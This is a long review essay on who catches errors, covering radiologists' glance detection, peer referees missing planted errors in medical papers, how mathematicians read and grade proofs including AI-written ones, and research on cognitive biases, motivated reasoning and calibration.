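Radiologists can detect some abnormalities faster than anyone could search an image systematically. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019) tested 26 radiologists, six of them still in training, and 26 people of similar age and sex who had never worked with X-rays. Each person saw 96 chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds each and said whether there was a nodule. Half of the images had one.

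The radiologists detected 64% of the nodules and the untrained viewers 49%. Overall accuracy was 63% for the radiologists and 54% for the untrained viewers, which implies that the radiologists wrongly reported a nodule in about 38% of the normal images and the untrained viewers in about 41%. Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.74 for the radiologists and 0.26 for the untrained viewers. Given one X-ray with a nodule and one without, a radiologist with average sensitivity would pick the one with the nodule about 70% of the time, and an untrained viewer with average sensitivity about 57%.

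These figures are probably too high for new images, because everyone had already seen the X-rays in earlier parts of the experiment. Even so, they are well below the d′ values of about 1.0 to 2.5 that Carrigan and colleagues cite for radiologists in normal conditions, who can look for as long as they like. A glance therefore provides useful information, but skill at finding difficult nodules depends mostly on looking for longer.

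In another part of the experiment, people pressed a key when a faint grey dot appeared shortly after an X-ray had flashed up. The X-ray was irrelevant to the task. Radiologists responded about 6 milliseconds faster when the dot was on the same side as the nodule than when it was on the opposite side, but untrained viewers showed no such effect. The nodules seem to have drawn the radiologists' attention even though the radiologists were not looking for them. The statistical evidence for this was weak, and the effect was no larger in radiologists with more years of experience.

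Some of this skill is hard to put into words. Nodules are most common in the upper part of the right lung. When asked where nodules were most likely, 58% of the radiologists chose that area, compared with 23% of the untrained viewers, but only six of the 26 radiologists said they knew the actual frequencies.

### What the fields have in common

In both fields, training evidently teaches people about their subject without making them better observers in general. Experienced auditors were better at judging the frequency of accounting errors, but not the frequency of words. *Visual expertise modulates resting-state brain network dynamics in radiologists* similarly reports that trainee radiologists recognised lung nodules better and faster than untrained people but were no better at recognising faces.

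That skill can be very specific even within a field. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists who saw only a small patch containing a nodule recognised it far better than medical students did, even when the image was upside down. Orientation did matter when the task depended on an overall impression of the chest. The radiologists must therefore have learned both what a nodule looks like close up and how a whole chest usually looks.

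Ability also helped in both fields, even after researchers accounted for experience or knowledge. Experience was a weaker predictor than knowledge and ability in auditing but the strongest predictor in radiology, probably in large part because the samples differed. All of Bonner and Lewis's participants were auditors with at least some relevant knowledge, while the radiology samples included people with none. Having some training rather than none makes a large difference, more than a few extra years do. A similar study of auditors and people who had never seen a balance sheet would probably have found a large effect of experience too.

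### Where looking differs from checking an argument

Smithson and colleagues cite research that found most errors in radiology are failures to notice an abnormality. A smaller but substantial share occur when a radiologist notices something but misjudges what it is. A radiologist who looks in the right place will often see a nodule, but someone checking an argument may understand every sentence and still miss a delocalised error, such as a contradiction between two sentences, because it can't be found by examining either sentence alone.

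The abilities that help are therefore likely to differ. Even visual tasks that seem alike draw on partly different abilities. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* compared X-ray inspection with searching for a particular letter among similar ones. Visual processing, which includes the ability to rotate objects mentally, predicted performance on both tasks. But performance on the letter search accounted for only a small part of the link between people's abilities and their success with X-rays. If two visual searches differ this much, we have little reason to expect object recognition to predict who will find a gap in a proof.

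Fluid reasoning is more likely to carry over, because it helps people solve new problems in any material. But the X-ray test is weak evidence about how much fluid reasoning would help someone check an argument. People taking the test knew that every trial contained exactly one nodule, and they learned the answer within seconds. Someone checking an argument may not know whether it contains any errors, and may never find out.

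Auditing lies somewhere between the two. An auditor who checks a list of payments for duplicates is doing something like visual search. One who notices that profits have risen while sales have fallen has to think of errors that could explain it, then work out what else each error would imply about the accounts. Tubbs's results suggest that experience helps auditors think of possible errors. Working out the consequences depends more on reasoning, but even an auditor who reasons well needs to know enough about the business to think of the right error.

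## Who finds the flaws in research papers and mathematical proofs?

Referees, the experts who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper, have to reason about the whole study to judge whether its methods could have produced the results and whether the results support the conclusions. Checking a mathematical proof is more purely a matter of reasoning, because the main question is whether each step follows from the ones before it. Most referees have spent years in research, and editors choose them for their knowledge of the subject. Yet when researchers planted errors in medical papers, most referees missed most of them.

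### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. The study mainly tested whether referees do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference. One group didn't know it was in an experiment, and its results did not differ significantly from the others', so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

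Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger test at the same journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. All three trials were about ways of organising medical work, so referees from any branch of medicine could follow them. The 607 referees knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each one.

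*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reported that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to groups. One likely reason is that proper randomisation defines this kind of trial, so anyone trained to assess trials knows to look for it and where to look. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Referees were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

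The referees differed a good deal in how many errors they caught. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9 errors. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of catching each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Luck therefore accounts for at most about half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The rest must come from differences in skill, effort or readiness to list flaws.

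A referee's score on one paper is therefore a rough measure of their ability to find errors. Suppose this ability correlates with IQ at 0.30. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a researcher who tested each referee on a single paper would expect a correlation of about 0.21. Testing each referee on several papers would give a better estimate.

The error counts probably also understate what the referees saw. One referee, who had received a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. An error count would have given him three out of eight. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their referees may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Other referees searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from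 published articles. Some of them assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

Journals often ask two or three referees to read a paper, which helps. If referees missed errors independently, three would together find about 64% of the major errors, or 5.7 of the nine. In practice they would probably find fewer, because referees tend to miss the same errors. A third referee adds little if none of the three would think to question a study's context.

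### What a day of training added

Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues sent one group of referees to a full-day workshop on assessing trials and mailed another group a package for studying the same material at home. A third group had no training. The table shows the average number of major errors the referees found.

| Group | First paper, before training | Second paper, 2–3 months after | Third paper, about six months later |
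|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the trained referees found 0.8 to 1.0 more errors than the untrained ones, roughly half a standard deviation. On the third paper, the gap was 0.5 to 0.7 errors and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight impact.

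The effect faded within months because the trained referees' averages rose slightly while those of the untrained referees rose more. The third paper may have been easier than the second, or the untrained group may have learned from two rounds of looking for errors. Dropouts also complicate the comparison, since referees who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it on average (2.11) than those who stayed (2.67).

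Training also made referees harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right verdict, since the paper had nine major errors. But the trial included no sound papers, so its results can't show whether training improved the referees' sensitivity (d′) or just lowered their threshold for criticism.

Other attempts to train referees have had similarly small effects. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials covering 616 referees, including Schroter and colleagues' trial, and found no effect on the quality of reports, although results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors.

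We can't learn much about deliberate practice from any of this. In some of these trials, the feedback was just a copy of the editor's rating of the referee's report, so the referee couldn't see from it which flaw she had overlooked.

### Which referees write better reports?

Arthur Evans and colleagues (1993) studied about 200 referees at an American medical journal and found that referees were more likely to write good reports if they were under 40, worked at a top academic institution, were well known to the editor and did not know who had written the paper. They estimated that a referee who met all four conditions had an 87% chance of writing a good report, compared with 7% for one who met none. Higher academic rank was, if anything, associated with worse reports.

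Nick Black and colleagues (1998) looked for predictors of the quality of referees' reports at the *BMJ*. Training in epidemiology or statistics was the only referee characteristic associated with higher ratings from both the editors and the papers' authors. Younger referees also got higher ratings from editors. Reports improved as referees spent more time on them, up to about three hours.

The value of statistical training is uncertain. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, found that formal training in statistics did not predict editors' ratings of their emergency medicine referees. However, a question about "formal training" may not distinguish a short course from a postgraduate degree.

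An experiment gives firmer evidence that statistical knowledge helps. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) randomly assigned some papers a statistician as an extra referee, and those papers ended up better reported. However, some of the benefit could have come from having another reader, regardless of expertise.

Quality ratings are also a poor substitute for counting errors. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, two assessors agreed closely on how many planted errors a reviewer's report mentioned (0.91) but less closely on its overall quality (0.65). The workshop raised the number of errors found by about 0.8 but the quality rating by only 0.16 on a five-point scale.

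None of these researchers gave the referees an intelligence test, but two of the predictors, working at a top institution and being younger, could partly reflect intelligence. Top institutions select for it, and fluid reasoning tends to decline from early adulthood, so younger referees may have a slight advantage. However, younger referees may also have had more recent training in research methods, more time to spend on a report and more reason to impress an editor. The studies are at most consistent with an effect of intelligence, and they give no way to estimate its size.

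### Contradictions that need only arithmetic

The referees in these trials needed to know how a good medical trial works. Finding discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true, takes much less knowledge. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked people to look for them in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The study still contained 39 discrepancies after it had passed peer review and critics had prompted the journal to re-examine the statistics.

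Some of the errors were simple arithmetic mistakes. The paper reported that 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain feature, which would be 36.2 patients. It also gave patients' average oxygen consumption as 1,546 at the start and 1,539 later, but recorded the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Most of these errors were slightly delocalised, because a reader had to combine two or three numbers to notice them, but none of the numbers was hard to find.

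The 260 readers ranged from medical students to professors. Together they made 4.7% of the possible detections, and 62% of them found nothing. Most readers (82%) missed the most noticeable discrepancy, a clear difference between the treatment and control groups at the start of the study. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a heart failure class of −24.8 for one patient, on a scale from 1 to 4. But one reader found 26 discrepancies, and the readers found two that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own long analysis.

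Experience made little difference. The number of discrepancies a participant found correlated at 0.13 with the number of papers they had published and at 0.22 with the time they spent. Even participants who had published research and spent at least the median time of about 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Half of the participants were medical students, who found fewer than the others, though the median was zero for both groups.

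Nearly everyone in the study could subtract 1,546 from 1,539, so ability and knowledge can't have been the main obstacle. Although Cole and colleagues had told participants to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies, many later said they had been comparing the two groups or looking for possible conclusions. Only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Participants had read the paper as scientists usually do, to find out what it showed, which seldom involves recalculating the numbers. Volunteers approached at conferences and workplaces also had little reason to keep looking for an hour.

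Errors like these are common in published papers. According to *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, researchers who closely examined 100 clinical trials found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 42 of the 50 that had been retracted and 24 of the 50 that had not. A discrepancy can be an innocent slip, such as a percentage that leaves out patients with missing data, so these figures don't mean that half of all trials reached wrong conclusions.

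### Beginners with a checklist

If reading habits are the problem, a tool that makes people check each item should help. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested such a tool in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, with 119 students and junior researchers who had never refereed a randomised trial. After online training with feedback on practice examples, each participant assessed one manuscript using the tool, which broke the task into small questions. In eight of its nine sections, they judged whether the manuscript gave essential information, such as how the researchers had randomised patients. In the ninth, they judged whether the manuscript's main outcome matched the one the researchers had registered in advance, since changing it later can make a failed trial look successful.

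The researchers compared these assessments with the journal referees' existing reports on the same manuscripts, scoring both against the judgments of pairs of experienced reviewers. On average, the beginners classified 6.39 of the nine sections correctly and the journal referees 5.03. The table breaks the results down into hits and false alarms, which are used to calculate d′.

| Flaw | Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
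|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Beginners with the tool | 86% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Missing information | Usual referees | 20% | 23% | −0.1 |
| Switched main outcome | Beginners with the tool | 61% | 23% | 1.0 |
| Switched main outcome | Usual referees | 11% | 2% | 0.8 |

The usual referees did no better than chance at spotting missing information. They were about as likely to complain about a complete section as an incomplete one. But they may still have had the skill, because nobody had asked them to check these items, and the researchers counted a referee's silence on an item as approval. Many referees were probably thinking about whether the treatment worked or the question was worth asking.

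The result was different for switched outcomes, where the beginners found far more than the referees did but also raised far more false alarms. The two groups were similarly good at telling switched outcomes from unswitched ones. Much of the difference in hit rates may come from the beginners' greater readiness to flag outcomes, or from the tool's instruction to compare the manuscript with the register. Switches were rare, so the hit rates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 44% to 77% for the beginners and 3% to 26% for the referees.

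The beginners also raised false alarms about missing information because their tool was stricter than the answer key. The tool counted a section as incomplete if a single detail was missing, while the experts who wrote the key objected only to gaps that would prevent someone from using the trial in a later review. Beginners could therefore apply the tool correctly and still be marked wrong.

The Java developers in the checklist experiment gained almost nothing, probably because many of them did not understand the code well enough to use the list. A beginner, though, can usually see whether a manuscript explains how the researchers assigned patients to groups. Checklists can therefore replace expertise when a paper leaves something out, but they help much less when recognising the flaw requires understanding the argument.

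### How people read proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four arguments, written by other students, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Only one was a proof. Another proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is. Every line of such an argument can be correct, so a reader finds the flaw only by comparing what it proves with the theorem.

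The students' first judgements were right 46% of the time. Someone who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75%. The Seldens then asked the students to think again and questioned them about particular steps, without teaching them anything about proofs. By the end, 81% of the judgements were right. With only eight students and one theorem, these figures are imprecise, but such a large improvement in a single interview suggests that the students' difficulty came more from how they read than from what they knew. The interviewer's questions may also have hinted at where the problems were.

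Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas and a smaller share on the words connecting them. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason one line follows from another. Proofs omit many such reasons, and a step that seems to follow may not be justified.

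This fits the idea that experts have learned where errors in an argument are likely to be. But few people with weak reasoning become research mathematicians, so the mathematicians also differed from the undergraduates in general ability, which the researchers didn't measure. Eye movements also don't show what someone is thinking. An undergraduate may stare at a formula because the notation is new, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a bad reading habit.

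The mathematicians did not always agree about which arguments were valid, even though the arguments were short. Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Keith Weber and Alcock (2013) followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, with 109 research mathematicians and one argument from calculus. The argument starts from the rule for integrating a power of x:

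∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c, for every k except −1

The proof then lets k approach −1, shows that the right-hand side approaches ln x + c, and concludes that this is the integral of 1/x. The conclusion is correct, but the proof assumes without justification that the integral of the limit equals the limit of the integrals, which is false for some functions. A mathematician could justify this step in a few lines.

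Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument as a valid proof, and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their minds. They seem to have thought that a proof at this level could leave out the step in question, since many should have changed their minds if they had simply overlooked it.

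A study of who detects errors in proofs has to choose whose standard to use. If a pure mathematician writes the answer key, an applied mathematician who understands the argument perfectly could be marked as missing an error. The problem is smaller for plain mistakes, such as proving the converse, than for omitted justifications, but real proofs omit many justifications.

### How far do expert graders agree?

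Several recent projects have paid mathematicians to grade proofs in bulk, mostly to test AI systems. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 evaluators, all with at least some doctoral coursework, to grade more than 1,300 proofs that AI models had written for 272 problems at the late undergraduate or early graduate level. Evaluators received only problems in areas where they had published. Two evaluators graded each problem independently whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

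They also tried to make the evaluators apply the same standard. Each problem had a marking guide, which the evaluators had revised to match their own criteria. A proof with a fundamental logical failure scored 0.25, while one with only an oversight in the explanation scored 0.9, so an omitted step like the one that divided the 109 mathematicians would not necessarily have decided whether a proof passed. Evaluators gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it took an unexpected route. The grading took more than 1,000 person-hours, or about 45 minutes per proof.

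Gonzalez and colleagues thought these expensive precautions necessary even for material that doctoral students learn in their first years. The precautions also make the graders harder to study, because once a third expert has settled a disagreement, readers can't tell from the final score that there was one. The evaluators qualified through their training and publications, not through a test of their skill at finding flaws.

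Henkel's *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs for competition problems. Human graders accepted 43% of the proofs. People scored 90.4% at judging them, against a baseline of 53.2%, presumably the score for giving every proof the same verdict. Because people also decided which verdicts were correct, the 90.4% is best understood as a measure of how consistently human graders apply the standard.

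Misjudging one proof in ten does little harm when many of the proofs are correct. Suppose a grader misjudges 9.6% of both correct and flawed proofs. If 43 out of 100 proofs are correct, she will pass about 39 of them along with five or six flawed ones, so about one in eight of the proofs she accepts will be flawed. If only ten out of 100 are correct, as might happen with much harder problems, she will pass about nine correct proofs and nearly nine flawed ones, so almost half of the proofs she accepts will be flawed even though her skill is the same.

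Experts can also overlook errors in problems they have written and reviewed. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, which leaves little room for disagreement about standards. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

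That figure counts every problem with an error that Epoch addressed, so it does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. The writers and reviewers were specialists in advanced mathematics, so a lack of knowledge or ability was probably not the cause. A lack of time is more likely, since properly checking a problem this difficult can mean solving it again from the beginning. The 42% is also not enough to calculate what share of errors the reviewers caught, which would require knowing how many they caught before the problems came into use and how many remain.

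## Do intelligent or expert people know when they are wrong?

The experts who overlooked errors in the FrontierMath problems may have run out of time, but some may have had no reason to doubt an answer that looked right. A checker has to suspect a mistake before she looks for it, and that is hard when the conclusion seems obvious, when she wants it to be true, or when the work is her own. Psychologists study these difficulties separately, testing whether people resist a wrong answer that comes to mind at once, whether they treat evidence evenly when they have a stake in the result, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

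### Wrong answers that come to mind first

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. This puzzle is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question brings to mind a wrong answer that a little checking would expose. The arithmetic is easy, so scores depend largely on whether people check. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that these scores predicted how well people avoided other reasoning errors, even after controlling for intelligence. They suggest that intelligence tests don't capture the tendency to settle for the first answer. One reason may be that the questions on an intelligence test look difficult, so people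 know they have to think.

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. One was the conjunction effect, which Frederick and Libby's experienced auditors showed when they judged two errors more likely to occur together than one of them alone. Others were anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and framing, in which people answer the same question differently when its wording changes.

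In a further experiment, people with higher ability were better at avoiding four other biases:

- Denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is more than 1.
- Probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, someone who guesses red 70% of the time will be right on 58% of trials, while someone who always guesses red will be right on 70%.
- Belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.
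- Matching bias, in which people test a rule by looking at the cases it mentions instead of the cases that could disprove it.

The last two are close to what a checker has to avoid. A mathematician who accepts a faulty proof because the theorem is true shows belief bias.

Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps people override a first impression only if something prompts them to. The studies of belief bias told people to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Anchoring studies usually give no such warning. Each person sees either a high number or a low one, never both, and so has no reason to suspect that the number affected their answer. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich's research group, reports that several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person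 sees only one version of the problem.

Intelligence is still related to reasoning. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, say that almost every bias in their group's earliest studies correlated with intelligence. Many of the group's samples were university students, whose restricted range of ability may have hidden part of the link. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people with a wide range of ability on three kinds of reasoning problem: the conjunction effect, neglect of background frequencies, and choosing the evidence that could disprove a rule. The ability common to these problems correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence and 0.56 with fluid reasoning.

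A correlation of 0.54 is higher than most in this field, partly because Burgoyne and colleagues removed the effect of random error in the individual tests. The common ability also accounted for performance on only some of the reasoning tests.

Attention control, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress an automatic response, correlated at 0.49 with reasoning. It fully accounted for the link between reasoning and working memory capacity, and partly accounted for the link between reasoning and fluid reasoning. A checker with a large working memory may therefore do better mainly because she can hold back a first impression, and less because she can remember more of the document.

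Someone checking a paper has been told only that something may be wrong. That is more warning than people get in an anchoring study, but much less than an instruction to ignore a particular belief. Even readers whom Cole and colleagues asked to look for discrepancies seldom recalculated the numbers. More intelligent checkers would probably have an advantage, but a smaller one than one would expect from the 0.54, unless the task prompts them to doubt specific steps.

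### Evidence for one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to produce and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and West told one group that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. In this group, 78.4% said the car should be banned. A second group read that Germany was considering a ban on an American car, the Ford Explorer, with the same crash record, and only 51.4% supported the ban. People above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as people below it.

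Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed such studies in 2013 and concluded that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one, they looked at 15 issues on which people's beliefs matched their own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less willing than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent half of the sample was no less biased on any of the 15 issues.

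Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues did the work closest to refereeing. They gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some with conclusions the reader agreed with and some with conclusions the reader disagreed with. People with higher verbal ability criticized both kinds better. But everyone tended to be harsher on the experiments whose conclusions they disagreed with, and verbal ability was unrelated to how much harsher. Suppose one reviewer finds four flaws in a paper she likes and six in an equally bad paper she dislikes. On this pattern, a more able reviewer might find six and eight. She is just as biased, but she misses fewer flaws in both papers.

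Many participants were university students, but range restriction can't explain all these results. Stanovich, West and Toplak report that several correlations were zero, and the usual correction leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. Favouring one's own side may also be partly reasonable. A researcher with good grounds for a theory should be more suspicious of one experiment that contradicts it than of one that agrees with it. But a checker also needs to examine the methods equally carefully in both cases.

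Ability predicted success in the belief bias studies, which told participants to set aside their beliefs, but not in the myside bias studies, which gave no such instruction. The instruction therefore seems to matter, and a journal could ask referees to judge the methods as if they had no opinion about the result. More intelligent referees might benefit most. However, the two groups of studies used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the instruction would work on referees.

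Open-mindedness, an obvious alternative to intelligence as a predictor, is linked to avoiding most biases but not myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak measure it with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that myside bias strongly affected which false claims people accepted in two studies, but none of 15 measures of individual differences, including cognitive reflection, reliably predicted who was more biased.

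People may be biased only about particular subjects, so that someone who is very one-sided about gun laws can be fair about diets. *Metareasoning*, which introduces a collection of research on how people monitor their own thinking, mentions another possibility. People may not notice that there is another belief to consider, and then being willing to consider it would not help them.

Subject knowledge did better in at least one study. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* reports that students who knew more about a controversial topic divided their attention more evenly between the two sides while reading and produced more balanced arguments afterwards. The study measured existing differences between students, so it can't show that teaching people about a topic would make them fairer. According to *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, research on whether analytic thinking weakens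 the influence of attitudes is contradictory, so the case for any one remedy is not strong.

### Do able people reason their way to the answer they want?

Dan Kahan and his colleagues raised the more worrying possibility that people who are good at reasoning use the skill to defend their own side. If so, more intelligent checkers might be more biased. In the experiment behind this idea, participants saw a table of results and had to say what it showed.

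*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Someone who compares 223 with 107 will think that gun control goes with more crime. But crime rose in about 75% of the cities with gun control and about 84% of the others, so the cities with gun control did better. Finding the right answer takes an extra step, as does finding a flaw in a paper whose headline numbers look convincing.

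Kahan et al. (2017) showed people a table of data, telling some that it came from a test of a skin cream and others that it came from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They varied the column labels, so that the data supported the cream or the ban for some people and counted against it for others. Overall, 59% of people misread the table. People who were better with numbers did much better on the skin cream version. Among those who got at least seven of nine questions right on a numeracy test, 75% read the table correctly when it was about the skin cream, and 57% did when it was about the gun ban.

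The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely a person with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the gun data correctly than a person with three.

| Political group | Data supported their side | Data went against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped people when the correct answer suited them and made little difference when it didn't. The gap in accuracy between people whose side the data supported and those whose side it didn't was therefore 25 points at low numeracy and 45 points at high numeracy. That 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could have been quite small. Kahan et al. think numerate people accepted their first impression when they liked it and did the extra calculation only when they didn't. A clever referee who behaved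 like this would closely check the papers she disagreed with and accept the others too easily.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among earlier attempts. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, covered 1,114 people and found no sign that Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines or lockdowns differently.

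Kahan's side did not accept the early failed replications. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's research site, questioned whether one of the first, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication. Kahan and a co-author also argued that small samples of easily recruited people could miss an effect that appears among typical Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address this objection. After confirming with one of the original researchers that a nationally representative panel was suitable, they recruited 2,355 people from it, about twice the original number. Each person read a table about one of five subjects, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the answer didn't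 suit them, with estimated benefits of 0.111 in one case and 0.110 in the other.

For gun control alone, the result tended in the opposite direction from the original. Political stakes made a difference of about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and only 2 points among those above it. A few of the paper's margins of error look like misprints, since one does not contain its own estimate, but the main result is clear enough from the rest.

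The larger study is stronger evidence, and its results agree with Klaczynski's work on flawed experiments. People with more ability seem to be more accurate whether or not they like the answer, and about as biased as everyone else, so there is little reason to fear that more intelligent checkers would be more biased. But the larger study asked members of the public one question about politics. A scientist whose career depends on a theory has a bigger stake and much more knowledge with which to defend it.

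### Knowing how sure to be

Researchers measure the match between confidence and accuracy in two ways. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches the share of answers she gets right. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Resolution is whether she is more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones.

A checker can have good calibration or good resolution without the other. Suppose she has judged 100 claims, 70 of them correctly, and says she is 70% sure of every one. Her calibration is perfect, but if she has time to recheck only 30 claims, she can't use her confidence to choose them, and she will find about 9 of her 30 mistakes. With good resolution, she would be less sure of the judgments she got wrong, and she would find most of them. Resolution is therefore more useful than calibration for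 deciding which claims to recheck.

In *Does domain matter?*, Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019) tested 136 people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability and recognising emotions. People who were less overconfident on one task tended to be less overconfident on the others. But good resolution, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, did not carry over between tasks. Measures of intellectual ability and working memory predicted calibration more consistently than they predicted resolution.

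Some of the link between ability and calibration is arithmetic. If two people are both 75% sure of their answers, and one gets 75% right while the other gets 55%, the more able one looks perfectly calibrated and the other looks overconfident. Resolution is hard to measure with a short test, because a person may give only a few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. That would make resolution look less stable across subjects than it is.

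Even so, the results fit the idea that people learn to sense their own mistakes separately in each field. A person who knows when she has misread a set of accounts may not know when she has misread a proof.

The abstract of *The role of cognitive ability in self-efficacy and self-assessed test performance* (2008) reports evidence more favourable to ability. People took a video test of customer service skills and then judged how well they had done. Their judgements were strongly related to their actual scores if they had high cognitive ability, but unrelated if they had low ability. However, knowing how well one did overall compared with others is different from knowing which of one's answers are wrong.

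People also differ in how sure they need to be before they decide. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive abilities, monitoring, and control explain individual differences in heuristics and biases*, gave 250 people seven reasoning tasks similar to the bat-and-ball problem. People with better fluid reasoning did better, as did people who were generally less confident and people who needed more certainty before deciding. The researchers propose that some people may check for errors more often, whether or not they have made one, and that people may not differ in their capacity to detect their own errors.

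If that is right, it is good news for anyone organising reviews, because requiring reviewers to recalculate every total is easier than finding cleverer reviewers. But the evidence is correlational, and the proposal is one interpretation of it.

### Experts outside their field, and experts on familiar ground

Experts can be wrong without noticing because their knowledge gives them quick, confident impressions, which may feel just as convincing when a problem only resembles the ones they know. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which ones they do well.

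Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes the stronger claim that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble those in their field but have different underlying causes. Mars argues that a novice who feels unsure will stop and think, while an expert recognises a pattern and sees no need to. When the expert does think harder, she uses the tools of her own field and ends up with a better justification for the wrong answer.

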